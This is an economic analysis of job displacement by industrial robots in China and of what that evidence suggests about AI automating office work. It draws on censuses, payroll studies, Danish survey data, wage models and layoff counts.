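
The results are estimates of gross displacement, the number of extra workers factories would need to make the same goods without robots. They do not show how many jobs China lost, because they leave out the jobs that robots create through lower prices and new tasks. Some robots also replaced older machines or did jobs that factories could not fill.

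The calculation also leaves out jobs lost at competitors and in local shops, as well as jobs lost to conveyors, dedicated machines and software, which may have replaced more people than robots did.

High turnover helps explain why so few factories announced mass layoffs. The 354,000 robots installed in 2025 could do the work of about 1.1 million people at the lower rate and 5.3 million at the higher one. If employees still quit as often as in the 2015 survey data, about 32 million would leave manufacturing firms each year. Even at the higher rate, most employers could shrink by hiring fewer replacements.

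### Who was right?

Pessimists overstated the job losses by treating estimates of what machines could technically do, or counts of everyone who had left a company, as jobs lost to robots. The World Bank report that supplied the most quoted numbers itself called the idea of technological unemployment a fallacy, pointing to American farms, which had 12 million workers in 1910 and 700,000 a century later. That adjustment took a hundred years, so the comparison offers limited comfort to a welder in Dongguan.

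Some workers were harmed, contrary to what the optimists concluded. Giuntella and colleagues found that unemployment rose in exposed cities. The rise is probably too large to be the effect of robots alone, but it is hard to reconcile with the *People's Daily* account of a labour market that immediately absorbed everyone.

Wages could rise nationally even as robots harmed workers in exposed cities. The 7.8% fall in hourly pay that Giuntella and colleagues estimate is less than one year of average wage growth in that period, so a worker in an exposed city could have had a raise almost every year and still fallen behind a similar worker elsewhere. A worker who lost a job at 50 and never found another would hardly affect the totals in a census of 100 million factory workers.

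The census trends do not show whether robots raised or lowered the national number of jobs, and neither do the city comparisons, which measure only effects in some cities relative to others. Both kinds of evidence are consistent with either a loss of a few million jobs by 2023 or a small gain. However, most of the 20 million job losses before 2018 must have had other causes.

### Is it different in 2026?

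New worries have appeared since the last census. In June 2026 Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster that the US government set up, reported that factories in Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang were bringing in robot lines for assembly and carrying. The owner of a metal-parts plant in Shunde, Guangdong, praised 20 robots that needed no wages, meals or insurance and worked around the clock. A former factory manager thought a firm that once needed 100 workers might now need ten.

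The same manager said that robots were not yet widespread and blamed falling orders and high labour costs for closing many private firms. A handful of interviews cannot separate these causes. The manager also said that a factory with robots does not have to pay idle workers when orders stop, which fits the finding from research on listed companies that robots make it easier to cut staff in a slump.

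Slow growth could make the same number of robots more harmful to workers. When exports and wages were rising fast, a displaced worker could usually find another employer, and a factory could cut staff by waiting for people to quit. If fewer people can find better jobs, fewer will quit, and firms that want to shrink will have to dismiss more workers. Radio Free Asia cites a Chinese research centre's estimate that 280 million people did "flexible" work, such as deliveries and day labour, in 2025, and its forecast of 320 million for 2026. These figures cover the whole economy and don't isolate the effect of robots, but they suggest that many people who lose factory jobs will end up in insecure work.

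Robots may also soon enter industries that had not adopted them. Xinhua describes trials in Chinese garment factories of robots that separate pieces of fabric and place them for sewing. Their maker, Aitu, says they succeed 97% of the time with one type of fabric and could pay for themselves in about 18 months. Many jobs are at stake, since textile, clothing and footwear firms still employ almost 11 million people.

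But a short payback period does not guarantee fast adoption. Frey and colleagues expected some industrial robots in China to pay for themselves in 1.2 years by 2017, yet most Chinese factories still did not use them. The garment robots also cannot yet run a whole production process without people, and a robot trained on one material may not handle another well.

There are too few humanoid robots to change the job totals soon. The government wants the capacity to deploy about 10,000 by the end of 2026, and China installs that many ordinary industrial robots every ten days. Shanghai aims to have 100,000 humanoids in factories by 2030. Even if each did the work of three people, they would replace about 300,000 workers, or 0.25% of China's manufacturing workforce.

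Ageing may limit job losses from robots. Lou Lingtong, Aitu's general manager, says that far more garment workers retire or leave the industry each year than robots replace. Lou sells the robots, but the shrinking working-age population makes the claim plausible. Where it is true, robots may mostly fill jobs that would otherwise stay vacant. That would not help older workers who still need a job and whose skills the machines have made less valuable.

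No economic census covers the years since 2023, and the next should cover 2028. Lou expects robots that work together on several garment-making tasks to spread between 2028 and 2030, so that census may also be too early to show their effect.

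## Which lessons from factory robots carry over to AI that does mental work?

People draw opposite lessons from China's factory robots about cognitive automation, the use of AI for mental work such as writing, coding, analysis and customer service. Both lessons depend on conditions that held for robots and may not hold for AI. Some say that two million robots caused no mass unemployment, so AI will not cause it either. Others say that robots hurt workers in the most exposed cities, so AI will hurt more people because it can do more kinds of work.

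### What the two arguments assume

The optimistic argument is strongest about how economies adjust. When machines cut costs, customers buy more or spend the saving on something else, and that spending pays for work that machines cannot do. In China, services added far more jobs than factories lost, and official urban unemployment stayed low as robots spread.

AI would follow the same course only if it displaced people slowly enough for resignations and retirements to absorb most of the job cuts, spending moved to work that AI cannot do, and the displaced people could do that work. China's experience with robots is a mild test of these conditions, because even in 2024 the country had only one robot for every 60 manufacturing workers.

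The pessimistic argument is that AI should do more damage than robots because any office can use the software, and even a small number of robots seemed to do harm. Manufacturing had only about one robot for every 300 workers in 2016, yet people in the cities more exposed to robots had already become less likely to have a job than people elsewhere. Some Chinese officials and economists share the worry. In the party newspaper *Study Times*, a researcher at a state think tank warned that generative AI will increasingly replace mental labour and displace white-collar workers too, according to Geopolitechs, a website on Chinese technology policy. Some economists expect a larger shock than the Industrial Revolution.

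This argument holds only if robots caused the whole difference, which is probably too large for robots alone to explain. It treats a loss relative to other cities as a loss for the country. It also assumes that people will lose any task AI can do, when AI may instead help them do it faster, and that AI saves employers as little as robots did. A much cheaper technology could displace more people but also create more demand for those who remain.

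### Comparing the conditions

Two studies from autumn 2026 allow a comparison, but only for American jobs. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, scored 774 occupations by how closely the abilities they require match what engineers want robots to do, and compared the scores with an existing index that does the same for AI. *What work can robots do?* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, estimates which tasks today's robots can perform and at what cost. The Chinese figures in the table come from Cheng and colleagues, Ma and colleagues and the economic censuses.

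| Condition | Robots | AI for mental work |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and time to install | Cost-competitive with people for 0.3% of US job tasks | Little to install, but deeply integrated in only 11% of the large US companies in the S&P 500 |
| US workers in highly exposed industries | 18% | 43% |
| Schooling of the most exposed | Low | High |
| Room for sales to grow | China's manufacturing exports grew by 30% in 2010 and shrank by 7% in 2016 | Differs between services, and largely unmeasured |
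| Shrinking workforce | Chinese factories struggled to attract and keep workers | College-educated share of China's labour force rose from 6.6% in 2005 to 18.1% in 2016 |
| Other work for the displaced | Services, which added 101 million employees in China from 2013 to 2023 | Robots or AI can do tasks that fill about 80% of US working time |

Cost slows the adoption of robots more than ability does. Anthropic estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings. If prices keep falling as they have, robots will need another 40 years to become cost-competitive for 10% of job tasks. A Korean news report on the study, *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), gives welding as an example. A robot with a camera and AI can make the weld, but automating the rest of the job, such as moving large parts, climbing ladders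 and checking quality, costs about five times as much as a person.

Unlike factory robots, AI for mental work needs no mounting, fixtures or safety fences, and a firm can give it to every office at once. But firms still have to reorganise their work around it, which is why few large companies have integrated it deeply.

The 18% and 43% figures show where exposure is concentrated, not how many workers AI could replace, because Sartor and colleagues call an industry highly exposed if its score is more than half a standard deviation above the average industry's. The figures would also be different in China, where far more people farm.

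AI's current abilities give a more direct idea of which jobs it could affect. Mertens and colleagues (2026), whose results Sartor and colleagues use, asked experienced workers to judge AI's answers to tasks from their own occupations. By their judgments, AI could complete about 52% of the tasks in computer and mathematical jobs acceptably without human edits, 42% in legal jobs and 12% in construction. These are averages for 41 models released between 2023 and 2025. The best models of late 2025 succeeded on about 70% of the tasks tested, compared with an average of 60% for all 41 models, and models have improved since.

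The workers most exposed to AI tend to be those least exposed to robots. Sartor and colleagues ranked 22 groups of occupations by exposure to each, and the two rankings had a correlation of −0.93. Construction and mining jobs were the most exposed to robots and the least exposed to AI, while computer and mathematical jobs were the opposite. Jobs that required more education were also steadily less exposed to robots. In China, too, people with the least schooling lost the most jobs to robots.

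How many jobs AI eliminates depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. The hypothetical firm whose robots did the work of 30 of its 100 people needed sales to rise by about 3.4% for every 1% cut in price to get back to 100 workers. Suppose instead that the firm sells software, wages are 80% of its costs, and AI does the work of 30 people for a tenth of their pay. Costs then fall by about 22%, and sales need to rise by only about 1.5% for every 1% cut in price. Jobs recover more easily when the technology is cheaper, as long as the firm passes the savings on to customers.

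*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) models a whole labour market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people, each to several firms at a time. Firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant and dismiss a person when the saving in wages covers the cost of firing. In the model, AI adds 7.2 percentage points to unemployment if customers buy only slightly more when prices fall, and almost nothing if they buy much more. Wages are fixed, so pay cannot fall to save jobs.

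An ageing workforce softens the effects of automation more in factories than in offices. Some robots filled factory jobs that would have stayed vacant, but the rapid growth of China's universities spared offices a comparable shortage of workers. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models an ageing economy in which AI raises wages unless it replaces labour far more easily than existing estimates suggest, although labour's share of income falls.

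### Why the range of other work matters most

The other conditions affect how many people lose their jobs and how fast, while the range of other work available determines whether they can find new jobs and at what pay.

People who left routine factory jobs in China mostly went into farming, trade, catering and social services. Industrial robots could do almost none of this work, so a welder who became a shop assistant no longer competed with them.

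AI can already do parts of many service jobs. Anthropic estimates that robots or AI can do tasks that fill 80% of working time. The rest is mainly highly interpersonal work and physical work that needs skills robots lack. In the near term, more work than that remains open to people, because robots can do most physical work only at a much higher cost. An accountant who loses a job to AI could still drive a van or repair boilers, the reverse of the move Chinese workers made from factories to services. But such work may pay less, and the newcomers would push down the pay of people already doing it.

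New tasks may also protect workers less from AI than they did from robots. Robots could not program or repair themselves, so technicians' jobs were safe. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, argue that new jobs mostly recombine old mental operations. Writing instructions for an AI model, for example, involves defining a goal, drafting text, reading the result and deciding whether to try again. An AI that can do all of these can do the new job from the start.

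The outcome therefore depends on how general AI becomes. If there is still valuable work that AI can't do, displaced people can move into it, as factory workers moved into services. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do every task that people can do, would leave no such work. That case can be studied with models of wages under AGI, but not with the robot data.

### Two models of wages after general AI

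Korinek and Suh model work as a set of basic tasks that differ in how much computation a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task that needs less than a certain amount, and that amount rises over time. Production needs all kinds of task, so plenty of one cannot easily make up for a lack of another. They also assume that everyone who wants to work has a job, so automation in their model affects pay but not unemployment.

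Wages in this model depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. Automation reduces the number of tasks that need people, while new machines raise output and make the remaining tasks more valuable. If automation gets too far ahead of investment, there are too few machines to do all the tasks they could do. People then work on the same tasks as machines and are paid only what it would cost to use a machine instead.

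Korinek and Suh's example starts with 61% of tasks automated. By their formulas, the starting wage is 1.40 units and the floor is 0.5, so a fall to the floor would cut pay by about 64%. With no new investment, wages would reach the floor once machines could do 82% of tasks.

They simulate four futures.

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise along with output, which grows by about 2% a year |
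| AGI in 20 years | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| AGI in 5 years | Machines can do everything after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The burst scenario is the closest to one in which AI rapidly takes over office work but stops short of AGI. Wages recover once investment catches up, but someone who was 55 at the start would be in their mid-60s by then. The scenarios are also sensitive to their assumptions. When Korinek and Suh add a scarce resource that cannot be reproduced, such as minerals, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and workers lose their scarcity value after 25 years.

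Restrepo, who developed the task framework with Acemoglu, looks further ahead in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). The paper assumes that computers can eventually do any kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. Its model separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts. Only bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing.

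In the long run computers do all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. People doing bottleneck work then earn the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. People in supplementary work earn less than that, because otherwise it would be profitable to automate their jobs. Wages stop growing with the economy, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

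That endpoint may be a long way off. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers perform about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18, so the computers match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Matching the brains of everyone alive would take at least 80,000 times as much computing power, though better algorithms may need far less computing power than a brain uses for the same job.

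Restrepo also finds that total wages end up no lower than before AGI, because otherwise a group of workers could cut themselves off from AI, produce what they used to produce and be better off. The two models have different starting points, so this is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh. Restrepo's model starts from an economy with no computing power, while in Korinek and Suh's, machines already do most tasks, which makes the remaining human work valuable. The wage floor of 0.5 in their model is what workers would earn with no machines. In both models, pay can therefore fall far below today's level.

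Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published reply to Restrepo, also think it is unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation, because wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job. Robot operators at the Dongguan helmet factory earned less than skilled cutters, which fits that pattern.

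Restrepo's account of the transition is more relevant to the next few years. If computing power is scarce, firms automate each task gradually and wages change smoothly. If computing power is plentiful and only AI's abilities limit automation, firms adopt each breakthrough at once. Wages can then drop suddenly, and they always drop when AI learns the last task that a group of workers could still do. Robots spread gradually in China because each firm had to buy and install every arm. Software that spreads as soon as it works would be closer to the second case.

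### Bottlenecks, human service and slow adoption

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, think the work that AI cannot do will hold back its effects. They imagine that AI does a set of tasks infinitely well while everything else stays the same. If those tasks account for a share *s* of GDP, GDP is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily some tasks can stand in for others. Jones and Tonetti assume that mental work accounts for a third of GDP and that σ is 0.3. GDP then rises by only about 18%. With σ at 0.5 it rises by 50%, and at 0.75 it more than triples, so the result depends heavily on a number that economists struggle to measure. The calculation also leaves the displaced office workers idle, when many would find other work and add to output.

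Bottlenecks matter even more for pay than for growth. In Jones and Tonetti's model, labour receives almost all income in the long run if people must always do a few per cent of tasks, because human work becomes the scarce input. Owners of capital receive all of it if machines can do everything, and between these cases the shares stay roughly as they are today. A small amount of work that only people can do could support wages for everyone able to do it, though the model does not cover whether a former accountant, for example, could do it.

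How soon AI affects the economy depends on which past trend it follows. If machines improve across the economy at the pace they did in American business as a whole, income per person in 2060 would be only 13% above its previous trend. If they improve as fast as computers did, growth would pass 6% a year by 2030. Both projections rest on shaky historical data, because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate which tasks machines had taken over and when. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between AI researchers and economists to how seriously they take bottlenecks.

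Some people will also want a human to do the work. Korinek and Suh show that wages can keep growing after AGI if society reserves enough "nostalgic jobs", such as priests and judges, for people. Thompson and colleagues point to sport, where people pay to see humans struggle. Restrepo doubts that this extends far, and asks whether parents would refuse a far better medical system for a sick child because it lacked a human touch. Demand for human service seems more likely to preserve particular jobs than to employ most of the people who now work in offices.

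Firms may also take years to use what AI can already do. An Anthropic analysis of how people use Claude at work estimates that language models could help with 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical jobs, while actual use covers 33%. Thompson and colleagues cite research which found that people would stay cheaper than computer vision for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of vision systems halved every year. This probably overstates the delay for office work, because a vision system needs cameras and custom training for each use, while one language model can serve many jobs.

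Slow adoption gives people more time to adjust, even though it doesn't change what AI can eventually do. In Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, which models the US economy in 2030, unemployment stays within its historical range if AI no more than doubles normal growth, but knowledge workers' pay and job prospects suffer in the fastest scenarios. The GDP projections, given in *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026), imply growth of about 2% a year without AI, 4% in the "substantial" scenario and 9% in the "extreme" one.

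### What probably carries over, and what does not

AI will probably harm some places more than others, as robots did, but the places will be different. Sartor and colleagues find that 58% of workers in New York City are in industries highly exposed to AI, compared with 43% nationally. In China, the highly exposed places are more likely to be cities of offices and software firms than factory towns like Dongguan.

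Firms that use AI well will probably grow, partly by taking business from competitors. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) notes that studies in France and Spain found this pattern among firms that use robots. Results for firms and results for cities could differ even more with AI, because an online service can take customers from rivals all over the country, spreading the lost jobs thinly across many cities. If AI reaches every city at about the same time, comparing cities will show only a small gap, even if the national loss is large.

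Firms will probably also cut jobs by not filling vacancies. Chinese factories shrank this way, and according to *Displacement Is Endogenous*, unfilled vacancies become the only form of displacement once AI costs nearly as much as people. This hurts people looking for a first job and older people looking for a new one. Older Chinese workers lost the most jobs to robots and did not take more training. The labour economist Cai Fang has warned that AI will hit young and older workers especially hard, according to Global Neighbours. Cai's *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?* proposes a response that includes better social welfare and hukou reform, which would also have helped migrants who lost factory jobs.

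The size of the effects does not carry over. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) warns against applying estimates of robots' effects in the United States to other countries or to future humanoid robots. The estimates apply even less to AI software, because nobody can say how much AI is equivalent to one robot per 1,000 workers.

The pattern of who loses from factory robots does not carry over to AI. Robots mainly hurt people with little schooling, while AI's abilities overlap most with the work of graduates. AI may also affect women more than robots do. American jobs with few women are the most exposed to robots, but Fortune (2026) cites an International Labour Organization report that women face a higher risk than men of losing work to AI. One reason given is that many women assemble electronics, which suggests that the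 report counts factory automation as AI.

AI will probably also spread faster than robots have. Anthropic estimates that each year robots become able to do about 2% of the physical work they could not do before, and installing them takes more time. AI's abilities are growing faster, and China's government is pushing firms to adopt AI through its "AI Plus" initiative. Zilan Qian, a researcher quoted by Fortune, expects that push to bring AI into some fields more quickly than in other countries.

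## Do the first measured effects of AI on jobs resemble those of robots?

In the United States, employers have cut back on hiring young people into the occupations most exposed to AI, much as Chinese factories with robots reduced their workforces by not replacing people who left. But pay has hardly changed, and in Denmark, firms that adopted AI have neither grown nor shrunk relative to others. It is still unclear how much of the fall in American hiring is due to AI.

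### Measuring exposure without counting machines

Studies of robots start by counting machines. AI software can't be counted that way, so researchers measure how much of each occupation's work AI can do.

Researchers usually measure an occupation's exposure to AI by scoring its tasks. Eloundou and colleagues (2024) used the AI model GPT-4 to rate how easily a language model could automate each task listed in O*NET, an American database of occupations and their tasks. Researchers then rank the occupations by score and divide them into five groups, from least to most exposed.

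Logs of actual use provide a check on the scores. The Anthropic Economic Index matches people's requests to Claude with the same list of tasks and separates "automative" requests, which hand a task over to the AI, from "augmentative" ones, in which the AI helps a person do it. The index covers only one company's models, and Claude itself classifies the requests.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (Webb, 2019) measured jobs' exposure to a technology by comparing the text of its patents with descriptions of job tasks. A patent for a welding arm, for example, would share words with a welder's job description. Low-wage jobs were the most exposed to robots, middle-wage jobs to software, and high-wage, non-routine jobs to AI. Employment and wages fell in occupations highly exposed to robots or software as those technologies spread, which suggests that the method captures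 real effects. But the AI patents Webb used predate ChatGPT, so they may describe a rather different technology from today's AI.

AI exposure scores support weaker conclusions than robot counts because an occupation's score usually stays the same from year to year. Most studies therefore compare more and less exposed occupations before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and their results include the effects of anything else that changed office work after that date.

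### Who is affected?

The most closely watched study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), updates a 2025 paper. It uses records from the payroll company ADP that follow the same American firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month.

The researchers find no widespread job losses. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% across the whole sample. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

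The job losses are concentrated in occupations where people hand tasks over to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10% more in occupations where this automative use was one standard deviation higher. For workers over 40, the difference was less than 1%. Augmentative use, where AI helps people do tasks themselves, had no clear link with the employment of young workers.

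The age pattern was the reverse with robots. Workers over 45 in exposed Chinese cities lost the most jobs. Some of the contrast comes from how the studies were designed. Giuntella and colleagues followed people who were already in the wage workforce in 2010, so they could not observe someone who would have joined a factory in 2014 but never did. Payroll records count everyone at a firm, so a drop in hiring lowers the total. Dong and colleagues found that young Chinese took service jobs instead of factory jobs, which looks more like the American pattern.

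AI may also hurt older people after they lose a job. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports research by the bank Goldman Sachs, which found that displaced workers were taking about five weeks longer to find a job and that those aged 35 and over were hit hardest.

The two technologies differ more clearly in the education of the workers they affect, because AI overlaps most with graduates' work. But in American occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment also fell in the jobs most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed, and this gap extended to workers up to age 30.

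### Do hiring or pay move first?

Hiring has changed first. In the American payroll data, young people's employment in exposed jobs fell behind their employment in other jobs because firms hired fewer young people into them, not because those already there became more likely to leave or lose their jobs. Rates of leaving fell after 2022 in all kinds of jobs, and among the young they fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in others.

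Chinese factories could shrink quickly by hiring less because so many of their workers quit. Fewer workers now leave American firms, so a firm that wants to shrink this way has to cut a larger share of its usual hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite a study by Hyman and co-authors (2026) that instead found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

National surveys are too small to settle the matter. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tests for the same pattern using the monthly US household survey. About 5.5% of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations moved to a less exposed occupation each month. That rate rose 0.9 percentage points relative to the rate for workers aged 30 to 49, but the standard error was 0.6 points, so the rise could easily be due to chance. Moves in the other direction hardly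 changed.

Base pay in the payroll data changed similarly in jobs more and less exposed to AI. Among people who stayed with their employer, it grew a little more slowly in exposed occupations at every age. The data leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which matter most in the well-paid jobs that are most exposed.

The strongest evidence on pay comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, software developers and teachers, about their use of chatbots. The 2024 round reached 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. The researchers linked the answers to government records of each worker's monthly pay and hours, and compared chatbot users with non-users in the same occupation before and after ChatGPT's release.

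Chatbot users earned more than non-users, by about 9% where employers encouraged use and 4% where they did not, but the whole gap existed before ChatGPT. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the estimated effect on earnings was close to zero, and the researchers could rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. The result was the same for daily users and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day. Of all users, 97.7% said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

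Hourly pay appeared to fall in Chinese cities exposed to robots, though that evidence is weak. AI may affect pay later than hiring, because employers rarely cut current workers' wages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest another possibility, that AI lowers pay in some jobs and raises it in others, so the average hardly changes.

### Do firms that use AI grow?

Chinese firms that bought robots before 2012 grew relative to other firms, partly by taking their customers. Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not grown relative to others by the end of 2024, and Humlum and Vestergaard could again rule out an effect on total hours larger than 2%. The rates at which these workplaces created and cut jobs did not change either.

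Denmark also lost early-career jobs in several exposed occupations, including software development and customer support, but workplaces that adopted chatbots did not lose more of them than others. The researchers could rule out that adoption cut young workers' share of jobs at those workplaces by more than a third of a percentage point. Since about 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbot use, adoption can explain at most 0.14 points of a total decline of about 0.6 points.

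This is the most serious challenge to the view that AI explains the American figures. The two studies cover different periods, but much of the American gap had already opened by 2024. They could both be right if firms stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work, whether or not they had adopted it, since comparing adopters with other firms would miss that effect. Humlum and Vestergaard mention hiring freezes of this kind as a possible cause, along with wider economic conditions.

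The time saved may have gone to other work, which would explain why adopters did not grow. Of the Danish chatbot users, 85% said they used the time for other tasks in their job. About 17% of users at workplaces with chatbot initiatives had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use, compared with 8% elsewhere. A welding robot takes over a whole station on the day it starts, so the factory can cut that job. A chatbot that saves each of 20 people half an hour a day frees more than one person's working time, but the firm has no single job to cut.

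By December 2024, however, chatbot users had become more likely than non-users to have switched occupation, often into IT support or office work. Earnings of the users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. The researchers think chatbots help newcomers do jobs they lack experience in. That would be the opposite of what happened to Chinese factory workers, who mostly moved to jobs that take less time to learn. But people often change occupation for better pay, so chatbots did not necessarily cause the switchers' faster earnings growth.

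The Danish results cover the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which could do much less than current systems. They also cover a short period, while the gains that Freeman and colleagues found among Chinese robot importers came from 12 years of data.

### Could something else explain the pattern?

The export slowdown makes it hard to tell how many jobs China lost to robots. The effect of AI on jobs is also hard to isolate, because the pandemic, a sharp rise in interest rates and the spread of remote work all affected American offices in the years around ChatGPT's release.

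Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these by comparing occupations that were alike in other respects. The table shows the change in employment from November 2022 to June 2026 in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, in percentage points. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Held constant between occupations | Aged 22–25 | Aged 35–40 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 (3.6) | +0.1 (3.1) |
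| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (4.1) | −1.1 (3.1) |
| Remote work | −15.2 (4.6) | +1.5 (3.9) |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 (5.3) | +1.3 (4.8) |
| All three | −8.0 (5.7) | +1.4 (5.0) |

Accounting for interest rates does not change the estimate. The researchers had already argued in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates poorly explain a fall concentrated in entry-level hiring. But comparing only occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the estimate, which is then only borderline statistically significant. In a second sample of firms, the estimate falls to about 6 points and could easily be due to chance.

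That result may mean that young graduates are struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, in which case the smaller estimate is more accurate. It may instead mean that AI is best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case comparing only occupations with similar shares of graduates would remove part of AI's effect.

The pandemic also distorted the trend before 2022. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others by mid-2020, but were back at their 2018–2019 position by November 2022. A return to normal therefore cannot explain the fall since then. However, Frank and colleagues (2026) found that jobs exposed to AI were already deteriorating before ChatGPT was released.

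The payroll firms also may not represent the country, because they are larger than average and few have fewer than ten employees. For 2022 to 2024, the payroll data show a gap of 13.2 points between young workers in the most and least exposed fifths. The American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows a gap of only 2.2 points, and the true figure could be zero. Small new firms missing from the payroll sample may have hired some of the young people whom larger firms did not.

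The American study has no equivalent of the foreign robot data used in studies of China, and it presents its findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. Its best evidence for AI's role is that young workers' job losses are concentrated where AI is used to automate work and have kept growing since interest rates stopped rising.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The count includes only announced cuts, so it leaves out hiring freezes and jobs left unfilled when someone leaves. Using a model that tries to capture the wider effect, Goldman estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in AI-affected industries as of June 2026.

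A similar count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas swings widely. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May and only 1,265 in October. The number rose to 20,992 in November, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). AI's abilities do not rise and fall this much from month to month, so the count mostly reflects the timing of a few large announcements.

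The "AI" label on layoffs is also imprecise. Challenger said that consumer-goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were now citing AI for layoffs, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Procter & Gamble, a consumer-goods maker, plans to use automation to cut 20% to 30% of the staff who make and supply its products by 2030. If the count of AI layoffs includes such cuts, some of those layoffs result from factory automation similar to that done by robots in China.

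Some companies may blame AI for job cuts they would have made anyway. From January to November 2026, cuts attributed to AI rose by 160% from a year earlier, to 142,393. But announced cuts of all kinds fell by 41%, to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Excluding government cuts, which fell by 92% from a very high level, the total still fell by nearly a quarter. Foxconn's shrinking workforce and Dongguan's subsidy figures likewise probably overstated the job losses caused by machines.

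Spending on AI can also lead to job losses, even where AI has not taken over the work. Technology companies are spending heavily on data centres, and Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, said in April that the money for some roles was going to AI whether or not AI had replaced the people in them. The same spending creates other jobs, and Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022, although this work ends when the buildings are finished.

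US national figures show no mass displacement. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, but unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). But Goldman finds that industries that use more AI have weaker job growth and higher unemployment. In August it said the effects were limited to a narrow set of industries and workers, according to Wilkins' *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (2026). By late October it saw them spreading from technology to finance, telecoms and administrative services.

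AI's effects on jobs could change in a recession. Goldman expects AI to displace about one in 11 workers and finds that firms have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Chinese listed companies with robots behaved similarly.

### Job advertisements and court rulings in China

Evidence on AI and jobs in China is thinner than the evidence on robots, and much of it comes from job advertisements. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) uses 752.6 million advertisements from five recruitment platforms to track what employers ask for, and 97.4% of them state a pay range. Online advertisements over-represent formal white-collar and service jobs in cities. This bias would be a serious flaw in a study of robots, but it matters less here because those are the jobs AI is most likely to affect.

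It is harder to measure hiring from the advertisements. Their number grows partly because the data cover more of each platform over time, so the researchers compare shares within a platform instead of totals. One advertisement may also lead to ten hires or none, and AI makes advertisements easier to write.

*Artificial Intelligence and Skills* (2026) studies how adopting AI changes the skills that firms look for. It links more than 200 million Chinese job advertisements from 2015 to 2023 with companies' patents and accounts. The data end about a year after ChatGPT's release, so they mostly reflect earlier kinds of AI. Patents are also better at identifying firms that develop AI than firms that only use it. Neither advertisements nor patents can replace payroll records, which show how many people firms employ and what they pay them.

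Chinese officials and courts have been clearer about dismissals. In December 2025 Beijing's labour bureau published ten model arbitration cases, including one about a worker who had collected map data by hand since 2009. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the employer automated all of this work with AI in early 2024 and dismissed the worker.

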